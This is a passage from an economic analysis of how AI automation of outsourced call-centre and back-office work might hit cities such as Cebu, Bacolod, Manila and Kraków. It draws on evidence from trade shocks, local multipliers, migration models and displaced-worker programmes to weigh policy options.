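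In Brazil, few workers left the struggling regions, and investment gradually went elsewhere. Economists had expected the gap to shrink as workers moved away and employers came for the lower wages. The tariff cuts were over within five years, so new cuts cannot explain why the gap kept growing.

Another of their papers, *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (2019), looked at what people did instead. In the first decade, more people in the harder-hit regions had no job. Later, many worked informally, without a registered contract or the benefits that come with one. Judged by unemployment alone, these regions would have appeared to recover.

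Many Filipinos and Indians also work informally, and few can afford to stay unemployed for long. If a large contractor in Bacolod closed, the city's unemployment rate might return to normal within a few years because the contractor's former staff were driving motorcycle taxis or selling food. They could still be earning far less than before.

Brazil's example may be too pessimistic for outsourcing cities in one respect. The Brazilian regions lost factories, and a steelworks or textile mill is slow and expensive to replace. Office buildings are easier to reuse, and a new employer with a reason to come can set up quickly, though an outsourcing company can also leave quickly.

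### What offshoring did to office workers in rich countries

Researchers know much less about the places that lost office work to Manila and Bengaluru than about factory towns. Most studies of services offshoring compare industries or occupations rather than places. *Fear of Service Outsourcing* (Amiti and Wei, 2005) found that employment grew no more slowly in British industries that imported more services.

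*Much Ado About Nothing* (Liu and Trefler, 2008) used American household surveys from 1996 to 2005 to compare workers whose occupations were more or less exposed to trade in services with China and India. This trade's effects on workers were tiny and, on balance, slightly positive, because American companies also sold services to those countries.

Three years later, the same two economists reached a gloomier conclusion in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (2011). This time they separated moves to better-paid occupations from moves to worse-paid ones. Over ten years, imports of services from China and India increased moves to worse-paid occupations by 17% and moves to better-paid ones by 4%. They also raised the chance of becoming unemployed by 0.9 percentage points. People who stayed in the same occupation earned 2.3% less.

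The second result is probably the better guide to what happened to individual workers, because moves up and down can cancel out in an average. Even so, the harm was modest compared with the China shock. Office workers were spread across the country, and demand for much of their work was rising as some of it moved abroad, as the growth in American customer service jobs shows. Neither is likely to be true of a city such as Cebu if AI takes over its calls.

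### A call centre closes in Waterford

In September 2011, the British telecommunications company TalkTalk announced that it would close its call centre in Waterford, a city of about 47,000 people in south-east Ireland, within about a month. The closure eliminated 575 jobs, roughly 3% of the city's total if 40% of residents had work. Ireland was in a deep recession, and the Waterford Crystal factory had shut two years earlier. The European Union later contributed about €2.7 million towards helping the workers find new jobs.

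That same year, three former TalkTalk managers set up a call-centre contractor in Waterford called Eishtec. It won work from other companies and expanded to other towns. Eishtec had about 1,400 staff in Ireland and Northern Ireland by the time the outsourcing arm of the Indian company Infosys bought it in 2019.

The experienced staff whom TalkTalk left behind presumably made Waterford an attractive place to start a call centre. Eishtec's total of 1,400 staff includes people outside Waterford, and it doesn't show how many of the 575 the company hired or whether they earned as much as before. But the case shows how a city can recover from losing one employer when other companies still need the same skills. People elsewhere were still answering TalkTalk's calls, and Waterford could compete for similar work. If AI had taken over the calls, Eishtec might have found far fewer clients.

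### How AI in outsourced work compares

Each of these cases differs in some way from AI automating outsourced work. The table shows the main differences between the cases with the best evidence on local effects.

| Shock | Speed | Workers affected | Demand for the work | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone exchanges | Overnight in each city, about 60 years nationally | Young women | Callers made more calls but dialled the numbers themselves | Machines did it |
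| Chinese imports | About a decade | Factory workers, of whom 78% had no degree and half were 40 or older | US factories lost sales | It moved to China |
| Industrial robots | One robot per thousand workers in 14 years | Mainly blue-collar workers | Lower prices raised sales somewhat | Machines did it |
| Brazil's tariff cuts | Five years of cuts, with effects that grew for 20 | Workers in protected industries | Local producers lost sales | Much of it moved abroad |
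| AI in outsourced work | Probably a few years, depending on contracts | Mostly young, many with degrees | Likely to grow more for software than for insurance claims | AI does much of it, and some moves to other offices |

AT&T employed just over 1% of American workers outside farming in 1920, and about half of its staff were telephone operators, so operators held about 0.5% of those jobs. Outsourcing provides up to 19% of jobs in Metro Manila and Kraków. If AI removed a third of outsourced jobs in Metro Manila, the city would lose about 6% of its employment, about three times the loss of factory jobs in an American commuting zone one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese imports. Young women easily found other work as operators' jobs were automated in the 1920s and 1930s, but those losses were too small to be strong evidence that Manila could absorb this one.

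AI could affect every outsourcing city at about the same time, whereas telephone exchanges went automatic one by one. An operator who lost her job in Lawrence in 1924 could still look for the same work in Lowell for another 15 years. If software replaced a claims processor in Cebu, contractors in Iloilo and Manila would have access to the same software. Long contracts and old computer systems will spread out the job losses, but that helps workers only if they or their employers use the time to prepare.

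**Age and education.** Outsourcing workers are younger and better educated than the American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition. This should help, since places with more graduates suffered less, but only if there are other jobs for graduates. People who would once have become telephone operators could become typists and secretaries instead, but clerical work is now among the jobs most exposed to AI. A dismissed call-centre agent who applies for a job in a bank's accounts department may be moving from one shrinking occupation to another. Restaurant work would still be available, as it was in the 1930s, but in the Philippines it would pay much less than outsourcing does.

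High attrition protects long-serving staff less than the average suggests. With 40% of operators leaving each year, a telephone company that stopped hiring two years before a changeover could in theory have reduced its staff by 64%. Yet many operators over 25 lost their careers, because the women who left each year were mostly young. Call centres also have a core of team leaders and specialists who have stayed for years. A city's 30% attrition rate is a poor guide to how easily these workers could find similar work.

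In most of these cases, the lost jobs did not come back through lower prices and higher demand. AT&T usually raised its charges when it introduced dial service, so the new jobs for young women came from other employers. American factory towns recovered through jobs in health care, schools and shops. Software may be an exception, but for cities that lose call-centre or claims-processing jobs, the best hope is probably other industries.

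When work moves elsewhere, the city that loses it can try to win it back or compete for similar work, as Waterford did. That strategy will still be useful for the harder cases that AI passes to people and for jobs that move from Kraków to India, but it won't bring back work that no longer needs people.

The lesson most likely to carry over is that a city's total employment is a poor guide to how its original workers are doing. After both the telephone changeover and the China shock, many of the new jobs were filled by people who had been children when the old ones disappeared. Cebu could have as many jobs in 2040 as it has today and still have thousands of former team leaders who never earned as much again.

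The wider economy will probably also matter, as it did during the Depression. Kraków, where unemployment is below 3%, can absorb dismissed workers more easily than a city where few other employers are hiring. An American recession would be particularly dangerous for Metro Manila and Cebu. Clients would have a stronger reason to cut costs with AI, and other contractors that might have hired the dismissed workers would be losing business at the same time.

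## Models of how places adjust, and what policy can change

When a call centre closes, its former staff stop buying lunch nearby, and some local cooks lose work too. Economists model how far such losses spread, how long they last and who moves away. In these models, a city's unemployment rate can recover without the jobs coming back, because people leave, stop looking for work or decide not to move there. Governments can probably do more to protect the workers' incomes than to save the jobs.

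### The local multiplier

The total number of jobs a city loses is

total loss = direct loss × (1 + m)

where m, the local multiplier, is the number of other local jobs that depend on each job serving clients elsewhere. If 10,000 call-centre jobs disappear and m is 1, the city loses 20,000 jobs. Some of the second 10,000 are at suppliers, such as cleaning and security firms. The rest are in the shops, restaurants and clinics where call-centre staff spent their pay.

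The best-known estimate, by the economist Enrico Moretti, is that each new manufacturing job in an American city went with about 1.6 new jobs in local services. He used the 1980, 1990 and 2000 censuses to compare cities whose industries were growing nationally with cities whose industries were not (Moretti and Thulin 2012, *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden*). When manufacturing jobs in a city grew by 10%, local service jobs grew by 3.3%, which comes to about 1.6 per manufacturing job because there were almost five local service jobs for each one in manufacturing.

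Well-paid workers spend more, so m should be larger for them. Moretti's estimate is 2.5 for jobs held by people with some college education, 1.0 for jobs held by people without it, and 4.9 for high-tech jobs. The split by education is very imprecise, and the true value of the 2.5 estimate could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 5.5. *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (van Dijk, 2017) split jobs by wage instead and found 2.0 to 2.3 for high-wage workers and no significant effect for low-wage ones. American call-centre jobs would mostly be in the low-wage group.

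Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Realistic Local Job Multipliers*, argue that the multipliers politicians quote are too high because they ignore how new jobs raise local rents and wages, which leads other employers to hire less. They estimate that each job gained in an American commuting zone supports 0.4 additional jobs at first, 0.9 after two years and 0.5 after five. If losses work like gains in reverse, a city that loses 10,000 jobs is down 14,000 almost at once and 19,000 two years later. After five years the loss shrinks to 15,000, because cheaper offices and labour have attracted other employers.

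Estimates of how many other jobs each IT or back-office job creates in India differ by a factor of about eight. A 2007 report by Nasscom and the research firm Crisil claimed four, according to Business Standard's *IT-ITeS to boost income, jobs*. Joshi (2009), in *IT and ITES as an Engine of Growth*, surveyed 100 households of industry workers and estimated 0.48. Her figure counts only less skilled workers, so it leaves out any extra teachers or doctors.

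Barnes (2015), in *The IT industry, employment and informality in India*, calls the claim of four jobs exaggerated. The study behind the claim had no official figures for the IT industry's purchases, so it simulated them from surveys and estimated that each rupee the industry spent produced two rupees of output across the economy. Barnes found 1.5 in official tables for 2003–04 but 2.6 in those for 2007–08, so the official data don't clearly contradict that estimate. Neither of his figures measures jobs. He argues more convincingly that the drivers, caterers, guards and housekeepers who serve the industry mostly work informally, with low pay and little protection.

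In the Philippines, IBPAP's *The Big PH IT-BPM Leap* targeted 1.1 million more jobs in the industry and 2.7 million more outside it by 2028, which implies an m of about 2.5. Gita-Carlos (2023) reports a version of the plan with 2.5 million direct and 6.3 million indirect jobs, which gives the same ratio. These figures are targets from a trade body that was asking for government support, not measurements.

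| Estimate | m | Total loss from 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| US, low-wage jobs | not clearly above 0 | about 10,000 |
| India, household survey | 0.48 | 14,800 |
| Sweden, average | 0.48 | 14,800 |
| US commuting zones, after five years | 0.5 | 15,000 |
| US, workers without college | 1.0 | 20,000 |
| US, average | 1.6 | 26,000 |
| US, workers with some college | 2.5 | 35,000 |
| Philippines, industry target | 2.5 | 35,000 |
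| India, industry claim | 4 | 50,000 |

None of these estimates is for call centres alone. Moretti and Thulin classed all Swedish services as local, so jobs at a Swedish call centre with foreign clients would count as jobs that depend on factories. American results for low-wage jobs probably understate the effect in Cebu or Bacolod, where a call-centre salary is high compared with what a cook or driver earns.

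A rough calculation gives a more plausible range for the Philippines. Outsourcing workers there received about 440,000 pesos each in 2021. If a quarter of this becomes pay for other people in the city, and they pass on a quarter of what they earn in the same way, each outsourcing job generates 110,000 / (1 − 0.25), or about 147,000 pesos, of other local pay. If a local service worker earns 500 pesos a day, or 130,000 a year, that is enough to support 1.1 local jobs. If both shares are an eighth instead, it is enough for 0.5. On these assumptions, a city that lost 10,000 call-centre jobs would lose 15,000 to 21,000 jobs in total.

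### Where the second loss falls

Ten thousand workers on 440,000 pesos a year earn a total of 4.4 billion pesos before tax. If those jobs disappeared, shops and food stalls near the offices would lose sales first, especially those that stay open all night because the staff work American hours. The jeepney and motorcycle-taxi drivers who take the night shift home would be next. Many of these vendors and drivers are self-employed, so they would lose earnings rather than a recorded job. An employment survey could therefore show a smaller multiplier than an income survey.

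When leases ended, landlords would have about 60,000 square metres of offices to fill, assuming six square metres per desk. The outsourcing industry made up 44% of active office demand in the Philippines in the second quarter of 2022, according to IBPAP. If that demand halved and nobody replaced it, total demand would fall by 22%, and construction workers would lose jobs too.

City governments would lose less revenue than one might expect from the lost salaries, because income tax goes to the national government. The national government returns part of its revenue to cities by a formula based mainly on population and land area, so a city keeps its share when a call centre closes. The city does lose local business taxes and, if buildings lose value, some property tax. An American city that relies on sales and property taxes is less protected.

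### When wages and rents do the adjusting

The standard model of how places compete for people comes from the economists Sherwin Rosen and Jennifer Roback, who published it in 1979 and 1982. People can live where they like, so they keep moving until no place is better than another:

wage − rent + value of local amenities = the same everywhere

Suppose a job in one city pays $30,000 and rent is $12,000, while a similar job in another pays $24,000 and rent is $6,000. If the cities are equally pleasant, nobody has a reason to move, since both leave $18,000 after rent. Now suppose the first city loses its call centres and its wage falls to $26,000. People leave until rent there drops to $8,000, at which point those who remain again have $18,000 and landlords have borne the whole loss. The city's lower wages and rents also attract new employers, which limits how far it shrinks.

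This model is useful for describing where a place may end up after several decades, but it describes the next five years poorly because it leaves out unemployment and moving costs. Moretti and Thulin use a more realistic version in which people have their own reasons for living somewhere, such as parents who need looking after. Only people who were nearly indifferent about where they lived move. Someone with strong ties to Bacolod stays and accepts lower pay, so part of the loss falls on workers after all.

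### Do people leave?

*Regional Evolutions* (Blanchard and Katz, 1992) studied what happened to American states that lost jobs between the 1950s and 1990. When a state's employment fell by 1% relative to the rest of the country, the gap grew to almost 1.7% within four years and then settled at about 1.5%. Unemployment still returned to normal in five to seven years, because workers moved to other states. Wages took about ten years to recover, and the lower wages attracted some new jobs, but not enough to replace the ones lost.

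House prices also fell, so people who kept their jobs could buy nearly as much as before. Blanchard and Katz therefore think people left because they couldn't find work, not because pay was low. They inferred migration from the other figures instead of counting movers. Their kind of analysis can also overstate the speed of recovery when the data series are short.

More recent work supports the main finding but suggests that adjustment is slower. *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (Foschi, House and colleagues, 2025) measured population changes directly and tested four kinds of local shock. In the first year, changes in unemployment accounted for about 80% of the change in employment. After five years, migration accounted for about 60%. People aged 20–35 moved most, which suggests that migration would help call-centre staff more than older team leaders.

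Foschi and colleagues also found that changes in arrivals mattered more than changes in departures, so a declining city shrinks mainly because fewer people move in. This helps residents who lose their jobs much less than the population figures suggest.

Amior and Manning (2018) explain in *The Persistence of Local Joblessness* why joblessness can stay high in a place for decades even when people move readily in response to job losses. Areas that lose jobs tend to keep losing them, and population never quite catches up. Suppose a city loses 10,000 jobs at once, and 40% of the people without work leave each year. After five years, fewer than 800 of the 10,000 are still there and jobless. If the city instead loses 2,000 jobs every year, the number rises to almost 2,800 after five years and stays close to 3,000 for as long as the losses continue.

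Automation of outsourced work could easily follow the second pattern. AI agents improve every few months, and contracts end at different times. A city might have just adjusted to losing its simple calls when clients automate the harder ones.

Losses can also outlast the shock that caused them. Yagan (2017), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, compared American areas that the 2007–09 recession hit to different degrees. For each extra percentage point that unemployment had risen in an area, people who had lived there were still about 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015, although unemployment rates had recovered by then.

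Migration also depends on the kind of shock. Bassler, Rinz and colleagues (2026), in *A Shock by Any Other Name*, rebuilt the main measures of local shocks for the same American commuting zones and years, then used tax records to follow who moved. When demand for a zone's mix of industries rose, about 5% more people moved in and nearly 3% fewer moved out. Competition from Chinese imports had hardly any effect on either. Bassler and colleagues warn policymakers not to apply lessons from one shock to another. No study has yet measured migration after AI automated a city's office work, so either pattern is possible.

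### Why cheap houses keep people in declining places

Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko pointed out in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (2005) that cities can add houses much faster than they lose them. If a house costs $150,000 to build, prices in a growing city stay near that level because builders put up more houses when prices rise. When a city declines, the houses remain and the price might fall to $80,000. A bad shock therefore reduces prices sharply but population only slowly.

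Cheap housing attracts people with low incomes and encourages those already there to stay. A homeowner may also be unable to leave, since selling an $80,000 house doesn't pay for one in a city with jobs. In *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, Matthew Notowidigdo found that low-skilled Americans recover more of their losses through cheaper housing and public assistance than graduates do, because they spend more of their budget on housing and receive more assistance. He argues that this explains why they move less, without assuming that moving costs them more.

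Both studies use American data, but the argument extends to the Philippines. A dismissed worker in Iloilo who can live rent-free in her parents' house would have to rent a room if she moved to Manila. If Manila's call centres are also cutting staff, she would have little reason to move.

### Adding time and moving costs

Newer models allow people to look ahead. One of the most detailed, from Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro's *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019), divides the American economy by state and industry. Every three months, each worker compares current and future pay in their present job with pay in every other state and industry. They also weigh the difficulty of moving, which varies from move to move, and their personal reasons to go or stay.

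For example, suppose another city pays $10,000 a year more, and moving there costs the equivalent of $40,000 in expenses, lost contacts and upheaval. A 28-year-old has decades to recover that amount, but a 62-year-old who plans to retire in three years would gain only $30,000, so she stays. Even the 28-year-old may wait if he expects a new employer to open nearby next year. Adjustment therefore takes years even though everyone in the model is making a sound decision.

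The model also includes the supply chains between industries, so a region can gain when another region's product becomes cheaper. Caliendo and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 American factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, yet made the country as a whole about 0.2% better off, with large differences between places. That average gain is little help to a region where most people work in the shrinking industry. In their model, people without work have chosen not to take a job at the going wage, so the model probably understates the harm from a closure.

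### Filipino workers and the exchange rate

The models rely on workers being able to move between American states, which share one labour market. When an insurer in Ohio replaces a claims worker in Cebu with AI, she can't move to Ohio without a visa. She can look for work in Manila, where contractors are buying the same software, or go abroad for a different kind of work.

Overseas work could absorb much of a small loss of Philippine outsourcing jobs. According to the World Bank, 2.15 million Filipinos left for jobs abroad in 2019. *Can the IT-BPM industry be an alternative for Filipino migrant workers* (2016) uses household surveys to show that outsourcing staff and overseas workers have similar profiles. But many overseas jobs are for nurses, sailors, builders and domestic workers, and call-centre agents don't qualify for all of them. If the industry lost a third of its jobs, about 630,000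 people would need other work. That is 29% of the 2019 outflow, and more than the 550,000 jobs the World Bank says the whole Philippine economy added in an average year after 2010.

The exchange rate would absorb part of a large loss. If clients bought fewer Philippine services, they would buy fewer pesos, and the peso would probably fall. A salary of 440,000 pesos costs a client $7,860 at 56 pesos to the dollar and $7,100 at 62. A weaker peso would help Manila compete with Bengaluru and help Philippine hotels and factories hire. It would do much less to win back work that an AI agent can do for a small fraction of either amount.

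A weaker peso also shifts income between families. A family that receives $300 a month from a daughter in Dubai would get 18,600 pesos instead of 16,800. A dismissed worker with nobody abroad would pay more for fuel and imported rice. Because the whole country shares the peso, it cannot fall further in Bacolod than in a province with no call centres.

Most workers who find neither a similar job nor one abroad would end up in informal work, as people did in the Brazilian regions that lost protected industries.

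### India, Eastern Europe and the United States

India comes closer to the models because people can move freely between its cities. Roughly a third of new graduates looking for work in the big cities come from smaller towns. If 10,000 people lost IT jobs in Bengaluru and a third of them were from elsewhere, about 3,300 could go home. If half of them did, Bengaluru would have about 1,700 fewer unemployed people and lower rents, but towns in Bihar or Odisha would lose the money those workers used to send and gain people who need jobs.

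Workers returning home would therefore spread the loss without reducing it, and make it harder to see. If India follows the American pattern, the number of graduates moving to Bengaluru will change more than the number of workers leaving.

Dismissed workers in Kraków can legally work anywhere in the European Union, but an accountant who speaks only Polish and English will find few jobs in Munich. Dao, Furceri and Loungani found that when a region loses jobs, more people stop looking for work in the short run in Europe than in America. However, migration within Europe now responds faster than it used to.

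Poland and Romania still have their own currencies, which can fall in value if their exports fall. Bulgaria gave up this option when it adopted the euro in January 2026. In a model of Europe by House, Proebsting and Tesar (2020), differences in unemployment across the euro area would shrink by a fifth if workers moved more readily, which is more than they would shrink with separate currencies. Making it easier for workers in Sofia to get jobs abroad may therefore help the city more than having the euro hurts it.

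American call-centre workers fit the models best. Someone in Albany, Georgia, can move to Atlanta without a visa. Foschi, House and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Labor Mobility and Unemployment over the Business Cycle* that for every 100 extra unemployed people in an American area, about 47 workers leave, net of arrivals. Most of the others stay, and in Albany cheap housing is one reason.

### Should governments help workers or places?

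A government can give money to people who lost their jobs, wherever they live, or try to bring employers to the city that lost the jobs. Economists long preferred aid to people, because aid to a place may keep people where there is no work, and because part of it goes to landlords through higher rents. If a subsidy brings 1,000 jobs to a city, the new workers bid up rents, and tenants who got none of the jobs are worse off.

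The case for helping places rather than only the workers who lose their jobs is that many people won't move, and a programme for dismissed call-centre agents does nothing for the drivers and cooks who depended on them. Foschi and colleagues treat the choice as depending partly on how much people move after a shock, with a stronger case for helping the place when they move less.

A large multiplier is not enough to justify a subsidy. Moretti and Thulin note that extra spending in local restaurants mostly redistributes money, and another city could have had the same benefit. The better argument for a subsidy is that people without work may lose skills and health as well as wages, and the government loses their taxes.

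### Infrastructure, subsidies and the cost of a job

The Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency, built dams, power lines and roads across a poor part of the South from 1933. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti (2014) compared the region with others where Congress had considered creating similar agencies but never did. The programme at first raised farm employment, but those gains disappeared after the subsidies ended. Manufacturing jobs kept growing for decades, and they paid better than farm work.

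Kline and Moretti conclude that the infrastructure made American manufacturing more productive and was worth its cost. Factories also benefit from being near other factories, but losses elsewhere offset Tennessee's gains from this, so a national government would not gain from moving an industry between its cities. Further infrastructure investment will probably do less in Cebu and Kraków, which already have good power and internet connections, than it did in Tennessee in the 1930s, when electricity was new to many farms and factories.

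In *Jobs for the Heartland* (2018), Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers found signs that extra demand for labour raises employment more in American areas where many people of working age have no job. They therefore suggested subsidising employment more generously in those areas.

The cost of creating a job through a subsidy depends on the place. Suppose a government pays $1,000 a year for each of 10,000 jobs, or $10 million in total. Where nearly everyone already works, perhaps 500 of those jobs would not have existed without the subsidy, so each extra job costs $20,000. Where more people are out of work, the number might be 2,000, and each extra job would cost $5,000. Kraków, with unemployment below 3%, would be a poor choice for such a subsidy. Bacolod might be a good one after a large closure, but people in informal jobs would be hard to count, and some of the "new" jobs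 would be existing informal jobs that employers had registered to get the money.

Tax breaks for a particular employer are usually an expensive way to create jobs. Moretti and Thulin list American deals worth $80,000 a job for a Toyota factory in Kentucky and $165,000 a job for a Mercedes factory in Alabama. Timothy Bartik concluded in a 2018 review of 30 studies that such incentives change the location choices of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them, and that the rest would have come anyway. Even at 25%, the Toyota deal would cost $320,000 for each job the incentive brought. If every two such jobs support one more, as in Bartik and Sotherland, the cost falls to about $213,000 per job.

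Bartik has found that advice for small businesses and training tailored to a particular employer create jobs at a fraction of that cost. He also favours spending the money in places with high unemployment, where residents are more likely than newcomers to get the jobs.

Another weakness of paying a call-centre company to stay is that it can still hand the calls to an AI agent when the agreement ends. A government could require the company to keep a set number of staff, but would then be paying for work that the client no longer needs people to do. By contrast, roads, reliable power and a good university are useful to whichever employer comes next.

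### Money and training for people who lose their jobs

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the best-studied programme for workers displaced by trade, paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits in the United States. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman estimated its effects by using the fact that approval was partly a matter of luck, because some officials approved more applications than others. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained but earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. Their annual earnings advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

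An official evaluation from 2012 was less favourable, finding that participants earned less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs. It followed participants for a shorter time than Hyman's study and compared them with people who had not taken up the help, who may have had better prospects to begin with. Hyman's method deals better with that problem.

The programme also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. Someone who went from a $40,000 job to a $30,000 one could receive half the difference, $5,000 a year, for two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that people just old enough to qualify returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years than people slightly too young. The extra tax revenue and savings on unemployment benefits probably covered the cost. Wage insurance seems well suited to call-centre team leaders, who can often find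 another job but not one that pays as much.

Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped taking new applications in July 2022, when its authorisation ran out. It would not have helped most people replaced by AI anyway. For much of its last decade, customer service workers could apply if their jobs moved to Manila, but not if a chatbot replaced them. Since an employer may offshore some jobs and automate others at the same time, a programme for AI needs to cover job losses whatever their cause.

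The European Union's globalisation fund now covers large redundancies from any cause, including automation, and normally requires at least 200 job losses. The planned cut of 900 shared-service jobs in Kraków would meet that threshold if it goes ahead. Governments have to apply for the money, which goes on training, advice and allowances for the workers, not to the employer.

In Waterford, the fund's €2.7 million came to about €4,700 for each job TalkTalk cut. The EU's auditors reported in 2013 that the fund was slow, with approval taking 41 weeks on average, and that about a third of the money had replaced income support governments would have paid anyway. Reports on the fund give the number of participants who found work, but without a comparison group they can't show how many would have found it without help.

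Philippine workers have much less to fall back on. The social security system pays a dismissed worker half of an insured salary for two months at most. Severance pay depends on why the employer cut the job. A worker with six years' service who earns 30,000 pesos a month is due at least 180,000 pesos if a machine replaced her, but only 90,000 if the employer was cutting staff to prevent losses. Employers therefore have a reason not to name AI as the cause. Workers on "floating status" have not been dismissed, so they may get neither payment for up to six months.

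Better unemployment benefits would reach these workers faster than any plan to attract new industries. They would also support the shops and drivers who depend on these workers, since the workers would spend most of the money locally.

### Does retraining work?

The average training programme has small effects. David McKenzie's 2017 review of evaluations from developing countries found that for every 100 people offered vocational training, only two or three got a job they would not have had otherwise. Programmes built around employers with vacancies have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) examined randomised trials of American programmes that screened applicants and trained them for particular industries, such as IT and health care. Participants earned 14% to 39% more in the year after they finished.

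Those trials took motivated applicants who had passed a test, and the programmes were small compared with the local labour market. Hospitals may hire all 300 people who train as medical technicians, but if a city trains 10,000, most will be competing for the same few posts.

In IBPAP's 2022 plan, more than 60% of Philippine outsourcing employers called training existing staff their top priority. This is sensible for an employer that needs more specialists. But if a centre cuts 1,000 jobs at level 1 and adds 200 at level 3, even perfect training leaves 800 people without a job there. They need other industries to hire them, and training can't create those industries.

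Choosing a training course is also harder now that AI can do much clerical work and programming. Nursing, electrical work and hotel management look safer because people have to do them in person, although the pay may be lower and nursing takes years to learn. Short courses linked to a job offer are probably the best use of a limited budget.

### Spreading centres to smaller cities

The Philippine outsourcing industry planned to put 54% of its new jobs outside Metro Manila, to share the benefits and depend less on the capital. Spreading out the jobs protects the industry against a typhoon or a transport strike in Manila, but not against AI, which can affect every city at once.

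Spreading the industry across smaller cities may make the local damage worse. Suppose the industry has 100,000 jobs in a capital with 6 million workers and loses a third of them. The capital's employment falls by about 0.6%. If the same jobs had been spread evenly over ten cities with 100,000 workers each, each city would lose 3.3% of its jobs, and the dismissed workers would have fewer other employers to try. Smaller cities also tend to get the simpler work that AI takes over first.

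Even so, a job that lasts eight years is worth having. A family in Bacolod can use the salary to pay off debts or put a child through college, and the worker doesn't have to leave home to earn it. The danger is that a city commits to the industry for much longer than the jobs are likely to last, for example by borrowing for 20 years to build an office park that suits only call centres. A mayor could instead ask for a shorter lease, offices that other tenants can use and a deposit towards severance pay, and could stop offering incentives once outsourcing provides, say, a tenth of local jobs.
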